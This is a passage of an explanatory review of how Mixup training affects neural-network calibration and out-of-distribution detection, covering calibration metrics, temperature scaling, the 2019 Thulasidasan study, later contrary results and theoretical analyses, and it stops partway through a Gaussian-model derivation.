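# How Mixup training affects calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty

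## Mixup, confidence and how calibration is measured

Mixup is a method for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, on blended examples. It overlays two training photographs, say of a cat and a truck, and labels the blend part "cat" and part "truck". Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *mixup* to raise accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the test error of one common network from 25.6% to 21.1%.

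Classifiers often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues found in *On Mixup Training* (2019) that Mixup reduces this overconfidence. In later experiments, Mixup sometimes pushed the probabilities too low and sometimes made unfamiliar images harder to detect. The results differ partly because the experiments used different measures, and a classifier can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

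### The Mixup rule

In standard training, each image comes with a one-hot label: a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. (Papers often call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM.) Mixup picks two labelled images at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), and trains on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

with the same weight λ, between 0 and 1, in both lines. At λ = 0.7 every pixel is 70% cat and 30% truck, and so is the label. A label that spreads probability over more than one class, as this one does, is a soft label. The blending happens only during training. Afterwards the network classifies ordinary, unmixed images.

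For each batch of images, the program draws a new weight λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to [λ(1 − λ)]^(α − 1). The parameter α is the mixing strength. At α = 1, every λ is equally likely. When α is below 1, values near 0 and 1 are more likely. At α = 0.2, about two draws in three fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with one in five at α = 1, so most blends look like one photograph with a faint trace of another. Values of α well above 1 concentrate λ near one half, and as α goes to 0, Mixup approaches standard training.

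Zhang and colleagues improved results on ImageNet (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and found that large values made the network underfit, or fail to learn even the training data well. On the smaller CIFAR datasets they used α = 1. Two papers that both report results "with Mixup" may therefore have used very different amounts of mixing.

Label smoothing is an older way to produce soft labels and is often compared with Mixup. It replaces each one-hot label y with (1 − ε)y + ε/K, where K is the number of classes and ε is a small constant. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for ε. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whereas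 Mixup also changes the image and produces labels that vary from one draw to the next.

### Confidence and expected calibration error

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

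Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The classifier is overconfident at that level if only 70 are correct and underconfident if 90 are. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were mostly overconfident. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence.

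The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, measures the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have confidence 0.65, and 28 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one.

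The ECE of 0.08 doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because the formula takes absolute values. This matters a lot for Mixup, which tends to lower confidence. An ECE of 0.05 both with and without Mixup could mean that Mixup had no effect on calibration, or that it turned overconfidence into equally large underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.06 and 0.02 in the example. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) drops the absolute value, which gives −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04 in the example, where the minus sign means overconfidence. Opposite gaps partly cancel in this signed version, but Seligmann and colleagues found that this seldom matters in practice, because most of their models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions.

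ECE also depends on the bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 predictions in the example would share one bin with accuracy 0.79 and average confidence 0.83, and the ECE would drop from 0.08 to 0.04 with no change to the classifier. Narrow bins make the estimate noisier because each holds fewer predictions. For ten perfectly calibrated predictions at 0.8 confidence, the average gap between accuracy and confidence from chance alone is about 0.10; for 1,000 predictions it is about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs et al., 2020) found that the bias from these chance gaps is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. ECE computed with equally filled bins is called adaptive ECE.

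The Brier score does not use bins. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, then averages these sums over all images, so lower is better. Unlike ECE, it also reflects how well the classifier separates easy images from hard ones. If the classifier in the example gave all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.79, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would be 0, but the confidences would not help identify which answers to trust. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) uses this flat profile as a counterexample to reading a low ECE as a sign of informative confidence.

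### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling repairs many calibration problems with little computation. It divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For example, if three classes have logits (3, 1, 0), the top probability is 0.84 at T = 1. At T = 2 the logits become (1.5, 0.5, 0) and the top probability falls to 0.63; at T = 0.5 they become (6, 2, 0) and it rises to 0.98. The first class remains the most probable at each temperature, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class.

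T is fitted, without changing the network, on labelled images that the network did not train on. The chosen value minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. Raw ECE is measured before this step and scaled ECE after it. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 15 bins, a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had a raw ECE of 16.5% and a scaled ECE of 1.3%, and fitting T took a fraction of a second. A lower raw ECE is therefore fairly weak evidence for a training method such as Mixup, since fitting a single number afterwards might have achieved as much.

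Temperature scaling is limited because a single T moves every confidence in the same direction. In the 100-prediction example, a T above 1 would bring the overconfident 0.95 down towards 0.85, but it would also lower the 0.65, which is already too low.

Another common tool is the deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to estimate a network's uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

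### Familiar, shifted and unfamiliar images

Researchers test a classifier's uncertainty in three situations, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

Calibration on familiar data is measured on test images from the same source as the training images. Temperature scaling assumes that test images come from this source, because the held-out images used to set T do too.

Under dataset shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, for example when a mammogram classifier is given images from a new scanner. Accuracy usually drops, and the model stays calibrated only if its confidence drops too. Each image still has a correct class, so ECE and the Brier score still apply. Many papers simulate shift with corruption benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C, a test set with added noise, blur, weather or digital effects at graded severities.

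In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task is to flag images that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a bridge shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. Every class the classifier could predict is wrong, so there is no useful accuracy for its confidence to match. Researchers use the term OOD loosely. Even Roschewitz and colleagues, who carefully separate shifted images from images unrelated to the task, call some of their shifted test sets OOD.

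### Why low confidence is not yet detection

An OOD detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the image as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence. The detector flags images whose confidence is below the threshold. Later scores use other information from the network, but the maximum softmax probability remains the standard baseline.

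Two metrics measure how well a score separates familiar images from OOD ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on CIFAR-10 against cropped photographs from another collection. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold.

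AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose three familiar images have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images have 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar image has the higher confidence in five of the six familiar–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6. Squaring every confidence gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36 for the familiar images and 0.49 and 0.25 for the OOD images. This lowers average confidence on the OOD images from 0.60 to 0.37 but improves neither metric. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 5/6. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of three familiar images means accepting all three, and the threshold that does so lets in one of the two OOD images both before and after squaring.

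Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the same holds for any strictly increasing map. But such a map can change the Brier score and ECE a great deal.

Detection depends on how far OOD confidence falls relative to familiar confidence, so it can get worse even when OOD confidence falls. If a new training method left the familiar images at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and the OOD images at 0.6 and 0.45, average OOD confidence would fall from 0.60 to 0.525, but only three of the six pairs would be in the right order, no better than guessing.

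Real classifiers also show that average confidence on out-of-distribution inputs doesn't determine how well confidence separates them from in-distribution inputs. In the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of uniform random noise an average confidence of 83%, yet the AUROC was 99% because real digits almost always received higher confidence. A CIFAR-100 classifier gave photographs of scenes a lower average confidence, 56%, but its AUROC was also lower, at 91%.

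Temperature scaling is nearly a harmless map of this kind, but with three or more classes it can change how images rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so A starts with the higher confidence. At T = 0.3, A's confidence rises to 0.59 and B's to 0.77. Sharpening takes most of the probability from B's three weak rivals but little from A's one close rival. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of classifiers that withhold doubtful answers, such swaps should affect very few inputs. Whether this holds for OOD detection is less clear. Liang and colleagues cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% using temperatures as high as 1,000, but they also made small changes to each image, so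 temperature does not account for the whole improvement.

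## The 2019 study that found Mixup reduces overconfidence

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to measure how Mixup affects calibration, as earlier work had looked mainly at accuracy. They reasoned that a one-hot label puts all its probability on one class, even when the image is blurry or ambiguous, so standard training in a sense teaches a network to be overconfident. Mixup replaces most of these labels with soft ones, and they wanted to know whether that would reduce overconfidence.

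"On Mixup Training: Improved Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Neural Networks" begins by showing overconfidence in VGG-16, an older 16-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100. Early in standard training, the network's confidence was below its accuracy. Later, its accuracy levelled off while its confidence kept climbing until the network was overconfident. With Mixup, confidence and accuracy stayed much closer together at the same stages of training.

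### Networks, datasets and rival methods

The main experiments used four small-image datasets. VGG-16 was trained on STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. Both VGG-16 and ResNet-34 were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. Each network was trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the reported calibration comes from the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

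The study compared Mixup with standard training, label smoothing and an entropy penalty. Its version of label smoothing differed slightly from the one defined earlier, giving the correct class 1 − ε and dividing ε among the other classes. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread, and is 0 when one class has all the probability. The penalty subtracts κ times the entropy of the network's output from the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. A larger κ discourages confident answers more strongly.

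Both rival methods soften the training signal without blending images, which makes them sensible comparisons. But the comparison was a bit uneven, because Thulasidasan and colleagues plotted calibration against α for Mixup and published no such curves for ε or κ. A NeurIPS reviewer, whose comments are public, had suggested including them.

### The overconfidence error

Besides ECE, the study used a measure of its own, the overconfidence error (OE). The reasoning was that confident mistakes do the most harm in risky applications. With the same bins as ECE, the formula is

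OE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × confₘ × max(confₘ − accₘ, 0)

The last factor is zero whenever accuracy is at least as high as confidence, so underconfident bins add nothing. The factor confₘ gives a gap more weight when confidence is high. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the 60 with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85 contribute 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.057. The 40 underconfident predictions contribute 0, so the OE is 0.057, compared with an ECE of 0.08.

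OE is useful alongside ECE because it shows the direction of the errors. A low OE alone doesn't establish good calibration, since a classifier that is underconfident in every bin has an OE of 0, however large its calibration error. *RankMixup* (2023), a proposal for training with Mixup, avoids this problem by using OE together with a matching underconfidence error.

### Results by mixing strength

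On STL-10 and CIFAR-100, plots of confidence against accuracy showed that most of the standard networks' predictions were overconfident. Mixup brought confidence closer to accuracy, most visibly for high-confidence predictions. Label smoothing, the entropy penalty and Mixup all generally improved calibration across the small-image datasets, and Mixup usually did best.

The benefit depended on α. At very small values, the network behaved much as it did under standard training. ECE was lowest at α between about 0.2 and 0.4, then rose at higher values as the network became underconfident. OE kept falling as α increased, so someone looking only at OE would have concluded that more mixing is always better.

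The clearest numbers are in an appendix, for ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.12% | 2.3% | 78.28% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 1.9% | 79.57% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10% | 79.54% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 8.9% | 79.08% | 6.6% |
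| Entropy penalty, κ = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) or 1 (CIFAR-100) | 95.55% | 4.6% | 78.47% | 60% |

At α = 1, Mixup's ECE is more than four times that of standard training on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute both increases to underconfidence. Accuracy hardly changes between the two Mixup rows, so a researcher who tuned α for accuracy alone could easily pick a badly calibrated network.

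The gains at the better α are modest. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was already well calibrated, and Mixup lowered ECE by only 0.4 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 gain is uncertain because a second table in the same appendix lists a Mixup-trained ResNet-18 with the same accuracy, 79.57%, but an ECE of 4.7%, almost no better than standard training.

The rival methods' poor scores are partly due to their settings. With ε = 0.1, the label for the correct class is 0.90. A network that learned to reproduce such labels would have a confidence of about 0.90, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5%, so it would be somewhat underconfident. The entropy penalty's 60% on CIFAR-100 is surprising but probably not a misprint. With 100 classes and κ = 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.28, so a network can be right 78% of the time and still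 be very underconfident. A much smaller penalty might have done far better.

### Manifold intrusion

Thulasidasan and colleagues pointed to manifold intrusion as an explanation for the underconfidence at large α. The idea comes from Guo, Mao and Zhang's *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018). Most arrangements of pixels look like noise. Those that form valid images make up a small part of the space of all arrangements. This part is called the data manifold, and each image on it is assumed to have one correct class. A blend of two images usually falls outside the manifold, where no class is correct, so its soft label contradicts nothing. Intrusion happens when a blend falls on the manifold and coincides with a real image of some class.

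Guo, Mao and Zhang give the example of handwritten digits, where an even blend of a 1 and a 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels this blend half "1" and half "5", while the training set contains very similar images labelled "8". No function can give one image both labels, so the network cannot fit both the original data and the blends, and it underfits. They also trained networks on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 data and found that a badly chosen α made Mixup perform worse than no mixing.

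It isn't clear that intrusion causes the underconfidence. Guo, Mao and Zhang studied accuracy and underfitting but did not measure calibration. Digits are also unusually prone to intrusion, because overlaid strokes easily form another digit, while an overlay of a cat and a truck seldom looks like a clean photograph of a ship.

The 2019 appendix gives a simpler explanation, which is that a larger α produces softer labels. This happens on every dataset, whether or not its blends resemble real images. When the two images come from different classes, the larger share in the label averages about 0.90 at α = 0.2, 0.84 at α = 0.4 and 0.75 at α = 1. These averages do not translate directly into the network's confidence in use, because it is then given unmixed images.

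### ImageNet and text

On ImageNet, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNeXt-101. Mixup noticeably improved calibration on ResNeXt-101, and more than label smoothing did, even though a network should be less able to memorize the labels of such a large dataset. On ResNet-50, Mixup had no such advantage over label smoothing, which noticeably reduced both ECE and OE compared with standard training. Mixup was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods on both networks.

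A conference reviewer asked about the change in trend between two of the ImageNet plots, but the published paper contains no explanation. Two networks are too few to tell whether depth or something else in the training caused the change. The ImageNet results do not support a general claim that Mixup calibrates better than label smoothing.

The researchers also tested Mixup on text. Blending two sentences word by word would produce nonsense, so they blended embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. They used a small convolutional network and three datasets: MR and IMDB, which contain film reviews, and TREC, which contains questions sorted by type. Mixup reduced ECE and OE on all three. The researchers left out the strongest language models of 2019 because they wanted to study calibration, not achieve record accuracy. The results show that the effect is not limited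 to images, but they provide little evidence about larger language models.

### Mixed images with hard labels

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change could improve calibration. It draws a new pair of images and a new λ each time, so the network rarely trains on the same blend twice. This makes memorization harder, which could by itself reduce overconfidence.

Thulasidasan and colleagues separated the effect of the blended images from that of the soft labels by giving each blend the one-hot label of the image with the larger share. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck was labeled "cat". The network still trained on new blended images, but without soft labels. Across several datasets and networks, this version lacked the calibration benefit of full Mixup, so the soft labels must account for much of that benefit.

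A network trained on one-hot labels can always lower its loss by raising its confidence. But if the label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck", the loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly those probabilities, and any more confidence in "cat" raises it.

Besides removing Mixup's soft labels, the control trains the network to be certain about ambiguous images, which may itself raise confidence. It labels a blend of 51% cat and 49% truck as certainly a cat, and a blend with the proportions swapped as certainly a truck, so the network has to give confident and opposite answers to two nearly identical images. The control shows that the labels must match the blends for calibration to improve, but not how much soft labels would help without blended images. Label smoothing comes closer to testing that, and in the study it usually helped, though generally less than Mixup.

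### Training for 1,000 epochs

In the published paper, ECE showed no upward trend when networks trained with Mixup for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times the usual length. One of the reviewers had asked whether Mixup-trained networks would become overconfident if they trained long enough. With Mixup, the training loss stayed well above 0 throughout, whereas under standard training it fell to nearly 0 and training accuracy reached nearly 100%.

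The steady ECE is good evidence that the effect lasts. The higher training loss is weaker evidence, although Thulasidasan and colleagues read it as a sign that Mixup prevents overfitting. Cross-entropy against a soft label cannot reach 0. For a label of 0.7 and 0.3, even a perfect match leaves a loss of 0.61. Part of the training loss therefore comes from the labels and would exist even if the network had memorized everything.

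Training length mattered more for Manifold Mixup, a variant that also blends hidden-layer activations. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, Manifold Mixup's ECE fell from 22% after 200 epochs to 6% after 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the same network's ECE rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, so longer training doesn't seem to reliably improve calibration.

### The first contrary evidence and the role of α

In March 2020, Maroñas and colleagues argued that Mixup does not necessarily improve calibration. They attributed this to the fundamentals of the method and supported their argument with experiments on deep networks. They proposed keeping Mixup but adding a new loss function based on Bayes decision theory. This is the theory of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given the probabilities of the outcomes, so good choices depend on accurate probabilities. They reported that the new loss function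 consistently improved the calibration of Mixup-trained networks and sometimes their accuracy too.

Mixup can fail in this way because its rule doesn't depend on how often the network is right. The same α produces equally soft labels for a network that will reach 96% accuracy and for one that will reach 79%. Confidence therefore matches accuracy only when α suits the network, whether by choice or by luck.

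Much of the disagreement with the 2019 study probably comes from the choice of mixing strength, α. On CIFAR, Maroñas and colleagues used α = 1, as Zhang and colleagues had in the original Mixup paper. Thulasidasan and colleagues mostly used smaller values, and wrote that these agreed with the original paper's best range, 0.1 to 0.4. But a reviewer of their paper pointed out that this range was for ImageNet, and asked for results at larger α. The table above includes results for α = 1. At that setting, Mixup made calibration worse on CIFAR, as the critics found.

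*Co-Mixup* (2021), which introduced a method for combining the most informative parts of several images, provides a separate check by testing ordinary Mixup on three datasets. Mixup raised ECE from 3.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.5% to 6.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but lowered it from 5.9% to 1.2% on full ImageNet. The Mixup-trained networks tended to be underconfident. We would expect these results if each dataset had the α that Zhang and colleagues recommended, with strong mixing on CIFAR and weak mixing on ImageNet. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the results don't prove that α explains the difference.

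α can't be the whole explanation, because the result also depends on how overconfident the network was to begin with. In the 2019 appendix, going from standard training to α = 1 on CIFAR-100 took ResNet-18 from an ECE of 4.9% to one of 9.1%. If the first error was all overconfidence and the second all underconfidence, confidence fell by about 14 percentage points relative to accuracy. The 110-layer network that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested in 2017 had an ECE of 16.5% on the same dataset. A drop of 14 points would have left it with an error of only 2 or 3%. This is a rough calculation, since the drop need not be the same for every network. But it shows how two careful teams could use the same α on the same dataset and report opposite effects.

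Greater depth alone seems unlikely to explain why Mixup failed in the 2020 experiments. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) found that Mixup reduced the maximum calibration error especially in deeper networks and did little for small ones. This error is the gap in the worst bin, rather than the average over all bins.

Later researchers have largely accepted that Mixup's calibration depends on α, which controls the mixing strength. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mixup's calibration as highly sensitive to this strength and treats underconfidence as its typical fault.

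### No comparison with temperature scaling

The 2019 comparison on familiar images left out temperature scaling, a correction applied after training. Thulasidasan and colleagues said that temperature scaling generally works well, but that they wanted to study the effect of soft labels during training. They included it in their separate tests on unfamiliar images. A conference reviewer had asked for both temperature scaling and ensembles in the main comparison, but the published comparison has neither.

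Leaving out temperature scaling is reasonable in a study of causes, but it matters to anyone choosing a method. Temperature scaling could correct much of Mixup's underconfidence at α = 1, just as it could correct a standard network's overconfidence. The order of the methods in the table could therefore change once each network has its own fitted temperature. According to *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), most work on Mixup and calibration also left out this step, and the resulting rankings may not be fair.

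## Why mixed labels lower confidence, and when a simple model predicts a benefit

The 2019 experiments traced much of Mixup's effect on calibration to its soft labels, but they did not settle how much a given mixing strength should lower confidence, or when lowering it helps. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) made progress on the first question by rewriting Mixup as standard training on altered data.

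### Mixup as shrinkage plus noise

A blend of 30% cat and 70% truck is the same whether the program drew the cat first with λ = 0.3 or the truck first with λ = 0.7. Both orders are equally likely, so we can let image i be the one with the larger share. Then λ follows the Beta(α, α) distribution restricted to the range from 1/2 to 1, and we write λ̄ for its mean.

Averaged over all possible partners, the second image is just x̄, the mean of the training images. The average blend built around image i is therefore λ̄xᵢ + (1 − λ̄)x̄. Whatever remains of a particular blend after subtracting this average is noise with mean zero. The same holds for the labels, whose mean is ȳ, which gives

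x̃ = x̄ + λ̄(xᵢ − x̄) + δᵢ

ỹ = ȳ + λ̄(yᵢ − ȳ) + ηᵢ

with the noise terms

δᵢ = (λ − λ̄)xᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ − (1 − λ̄)x̄

ηᵢ = (λ − λ̄)yᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ − (1 − λ̄)ȳ

This rewriting is exact and holds for any network and any loss. Mixup shrinks every image and every label towards the dataset mean by the factor λ̄, then adds noise. The mean of a large photo collection is close to a grey blur, so shrinking an image towards it is much like lowering its contrast. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* later built ablations on this split between shrinkage and noise.

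### Ten balanced classes

At α = 1, λ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, so λ̄ = 0.75. With ten equally common classes, every entry of ȳ is 0.1. The average target is therefore 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 for the true class and 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.025 for each other class. Label smoothing with ε = 0.25 gives the same targets. The true-class target can also be found by counting partners. On average, one in ten comes from the same class and leaves the label at 1, while the other nine lower it to an average of 0.75, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775.

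In general the shrunken labels equal label smoothing with ε = 1 − λ̄, as long as the classes are balanced. (If they aren't, the labels shrink towards the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution.) For ten balanced classes:

| Mixing strength α | λ̄ | Equivalent ε | Average target for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
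| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At α = 1, the equivalent ε is well above the usual range for label smoothing.

The target of 0.775 is for the faded image, but at test time the network receives images at full contrast. Suppose its logits grow in proportion to an image's distance from the mean image. To give the faded image a probability of 0.775, the correct logit must exceed each of the others by ln(0.775/0.025) = 3.43. On the original image the difference is 3.43/0.75 = 4.58, which gives a probability of 0.92. Real networks won't follow this rule exactly, but the estimate is roughly right. The 2019 study's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 10% at α = 1, which implies an average confidence of about 86% if all of that error was underconfidence.

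Carratino and colleagues proved that Mixup does not change a linear model fitted by least squares, because the shrinkage of the inputs and the shrinkage of the outputs cancel. A softmax classifier is different because predicting a probability of 1 requires an infinite gap between logits, while predicting 0.775 requires only a modest one.

They also proved that a linear softmax classifier trained on the smoothed labels has an average entropy on the training data of at least λ̄ times what it would have with one-hot labels, plus (1 − λ̄) times the entropy of ȳ. For ten balanced classes at α = 1, the second term alone is 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.58, so the classifier stays unsure even when training on one-hot labels would make it almost certain. This result covers only the effect of the labels, with the images left unshrunk. The evidence for real networks is empirical. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional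 network called LeNet was very confident after standard training, less confident with label smoothing, and less still with Mixup.

### What the noise adds

If Mixup's shrinkage is just label smoothing on low-contrast images, any further difference between the two methods must come from the noise Mixup adds. That noise is substantial. At α = 1 with ten classes, the true-class label has a mean of 0.775 and a standard deviation of about 0.16.

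The label noise has an effect only because the image and label vary together, with the same λ and the same partner. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so if the label varied while the image stayed fixed, only the average label would matter. When a blend contains more of a truck image, its label also gives more weight to "truck". Mixup therefore trains the network on how its output should change as the image changes, which label smoothing doesn't do.

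Carratino and colleagues analysed the effect of this noise on the network by replacing the loss with a second-order Taylor approximation, which turns the noise into penalty terms. One penalty grows with the difference between the network's Jacobian (the rates at which its outputs change with each pixel) and the slopes of a linear regression of labels on images. This penalty pushes the network to behave like a good linear model near the training data.

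This penalty fades as predictions approach certainty. Soft labels keep predictions away from certainty, so the penalty stays active even on easy images. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction may explain why mixing only the images works poorly. Their explanation is consistent with the 2019 control, in which blended images with one-hot labels gave no comparable calibration benefit.

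The Taylor approximation is reliable only for small noise, and Mixup adds large noise by blending in up to half of another photograph. Even so, a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss closely matched one trained with real Mixup, in both training and test performance. The approximate loss left out a penalty on the network's second derivatives because the penalty had made training unstable.

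### Correcting predictions at test time

The decomposition also shows a mismatch between training and use. A Mixup-trained network has learned to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, and then people give it ordinary images and read its outputs as ordinary predictions. Carratino and colleagues proposed undoing both shrinkages. For a test image x, one computes the logits f at the faded image and rescales them:

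corrected logits = (1/λ̄) × f(λ̄x + (1 − λ̄)x̄) + (1 − 1/λ̄) × ȳ

With balanced classes, the last term adds the same constant to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. The remaining terms apply temperature scaling to the faded image's logits, with T = λ̄. At α = 1, T is 0.75, which raises confidence. Because α determines T, no held-out data is needed to fit it.

In the ten-class example, a network that gives the faded image exactly 0.775 would have a corrected probability of 0.92. This matches the earlier figure because the correction has no effect when logits grow in proportion to distance from the mean image. The correction works on logits, so it does not exactly reverse the label shrinkage. Reversing the shrinkage on the probabilities themselves would turn 0.775 back into 1.

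On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correction generally raised the accuracy of Mixup-trained ResNet-34 networks and lowered their test loss and ECE. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reduced ECE from 7.1% to 2.8% at α = 0.5 but raised it from 2.4% to 2.9% at α = 0.25. The correction always made networks from standard training worse, as expected if it repairs something specific to Mixup.

The gains did not carry over to corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark for ImageNet, the correction raised ECE from 7.9% to 11.0% at α = 0.5. It also worsened almost every metric on the corrupted CIFAR datasets, more so as the corruption became more severe. A likely reason is that corruption lowers accuracy, so Mixup's low confidence becomes an advantage, and the correction raises that confidence.

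### A Gaussian model of when Mixup helps

Lower confidence improves calibration only in a classifier that is already overconfident. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* formalizes this for a very simple classifier whose overconfidence one can calculate.

The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of p numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred at yθ, with variance 1 in every direction. (The variance can have any known value; 1 keeps the formulas short.) The vector θ is unknown, and its length determines how far apart the classes are. Given n labelled examples, the classifier estimates θ by a plain average:

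θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

The classifier predicts the sign of the score v = θ̂ᵀx and gives class +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). This formula would give the exact probability if θ̂ were replaced by the true θ, so any miscalibration comes from estimating θ with limited data.

For this classifier, some choice of Beta distribution for λ gives Mixup a lower ECE than standard training when p/n is within a certain range bounded away from zero. This holds with high probability when p and n are both large and the length of θ is bounded. If p/n is close enough to zero, any fixed amount of Mixup makes ECE worse. A further theorem shows that when the classes are far enough apart, increasing mixing slightly from zero lowers ECE, and lowers it more when p/n is larger.

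The proof first asks how often class +1 is correct among inputs with a given score v. Within each class the scores are Gaussian, so Bayes' rule gives the true probability as 1/(1 + e^(−2ρv)), where

ρ = θ̂ᵀθ / ‖θ̂‖²

The classifier computes its probability from 2v, but the correct value is 2ρv, so it is perfectly calibrated if ρ = 1 and overconfident if ρ is smaller.

Next comes the size of ρ. Each of the p coordinates of θ̂ has an estimation error with variance 1/n, so together they add about p/n to its squared length. The errors point in random directions and barely change the overlap with θ. For large p and n,

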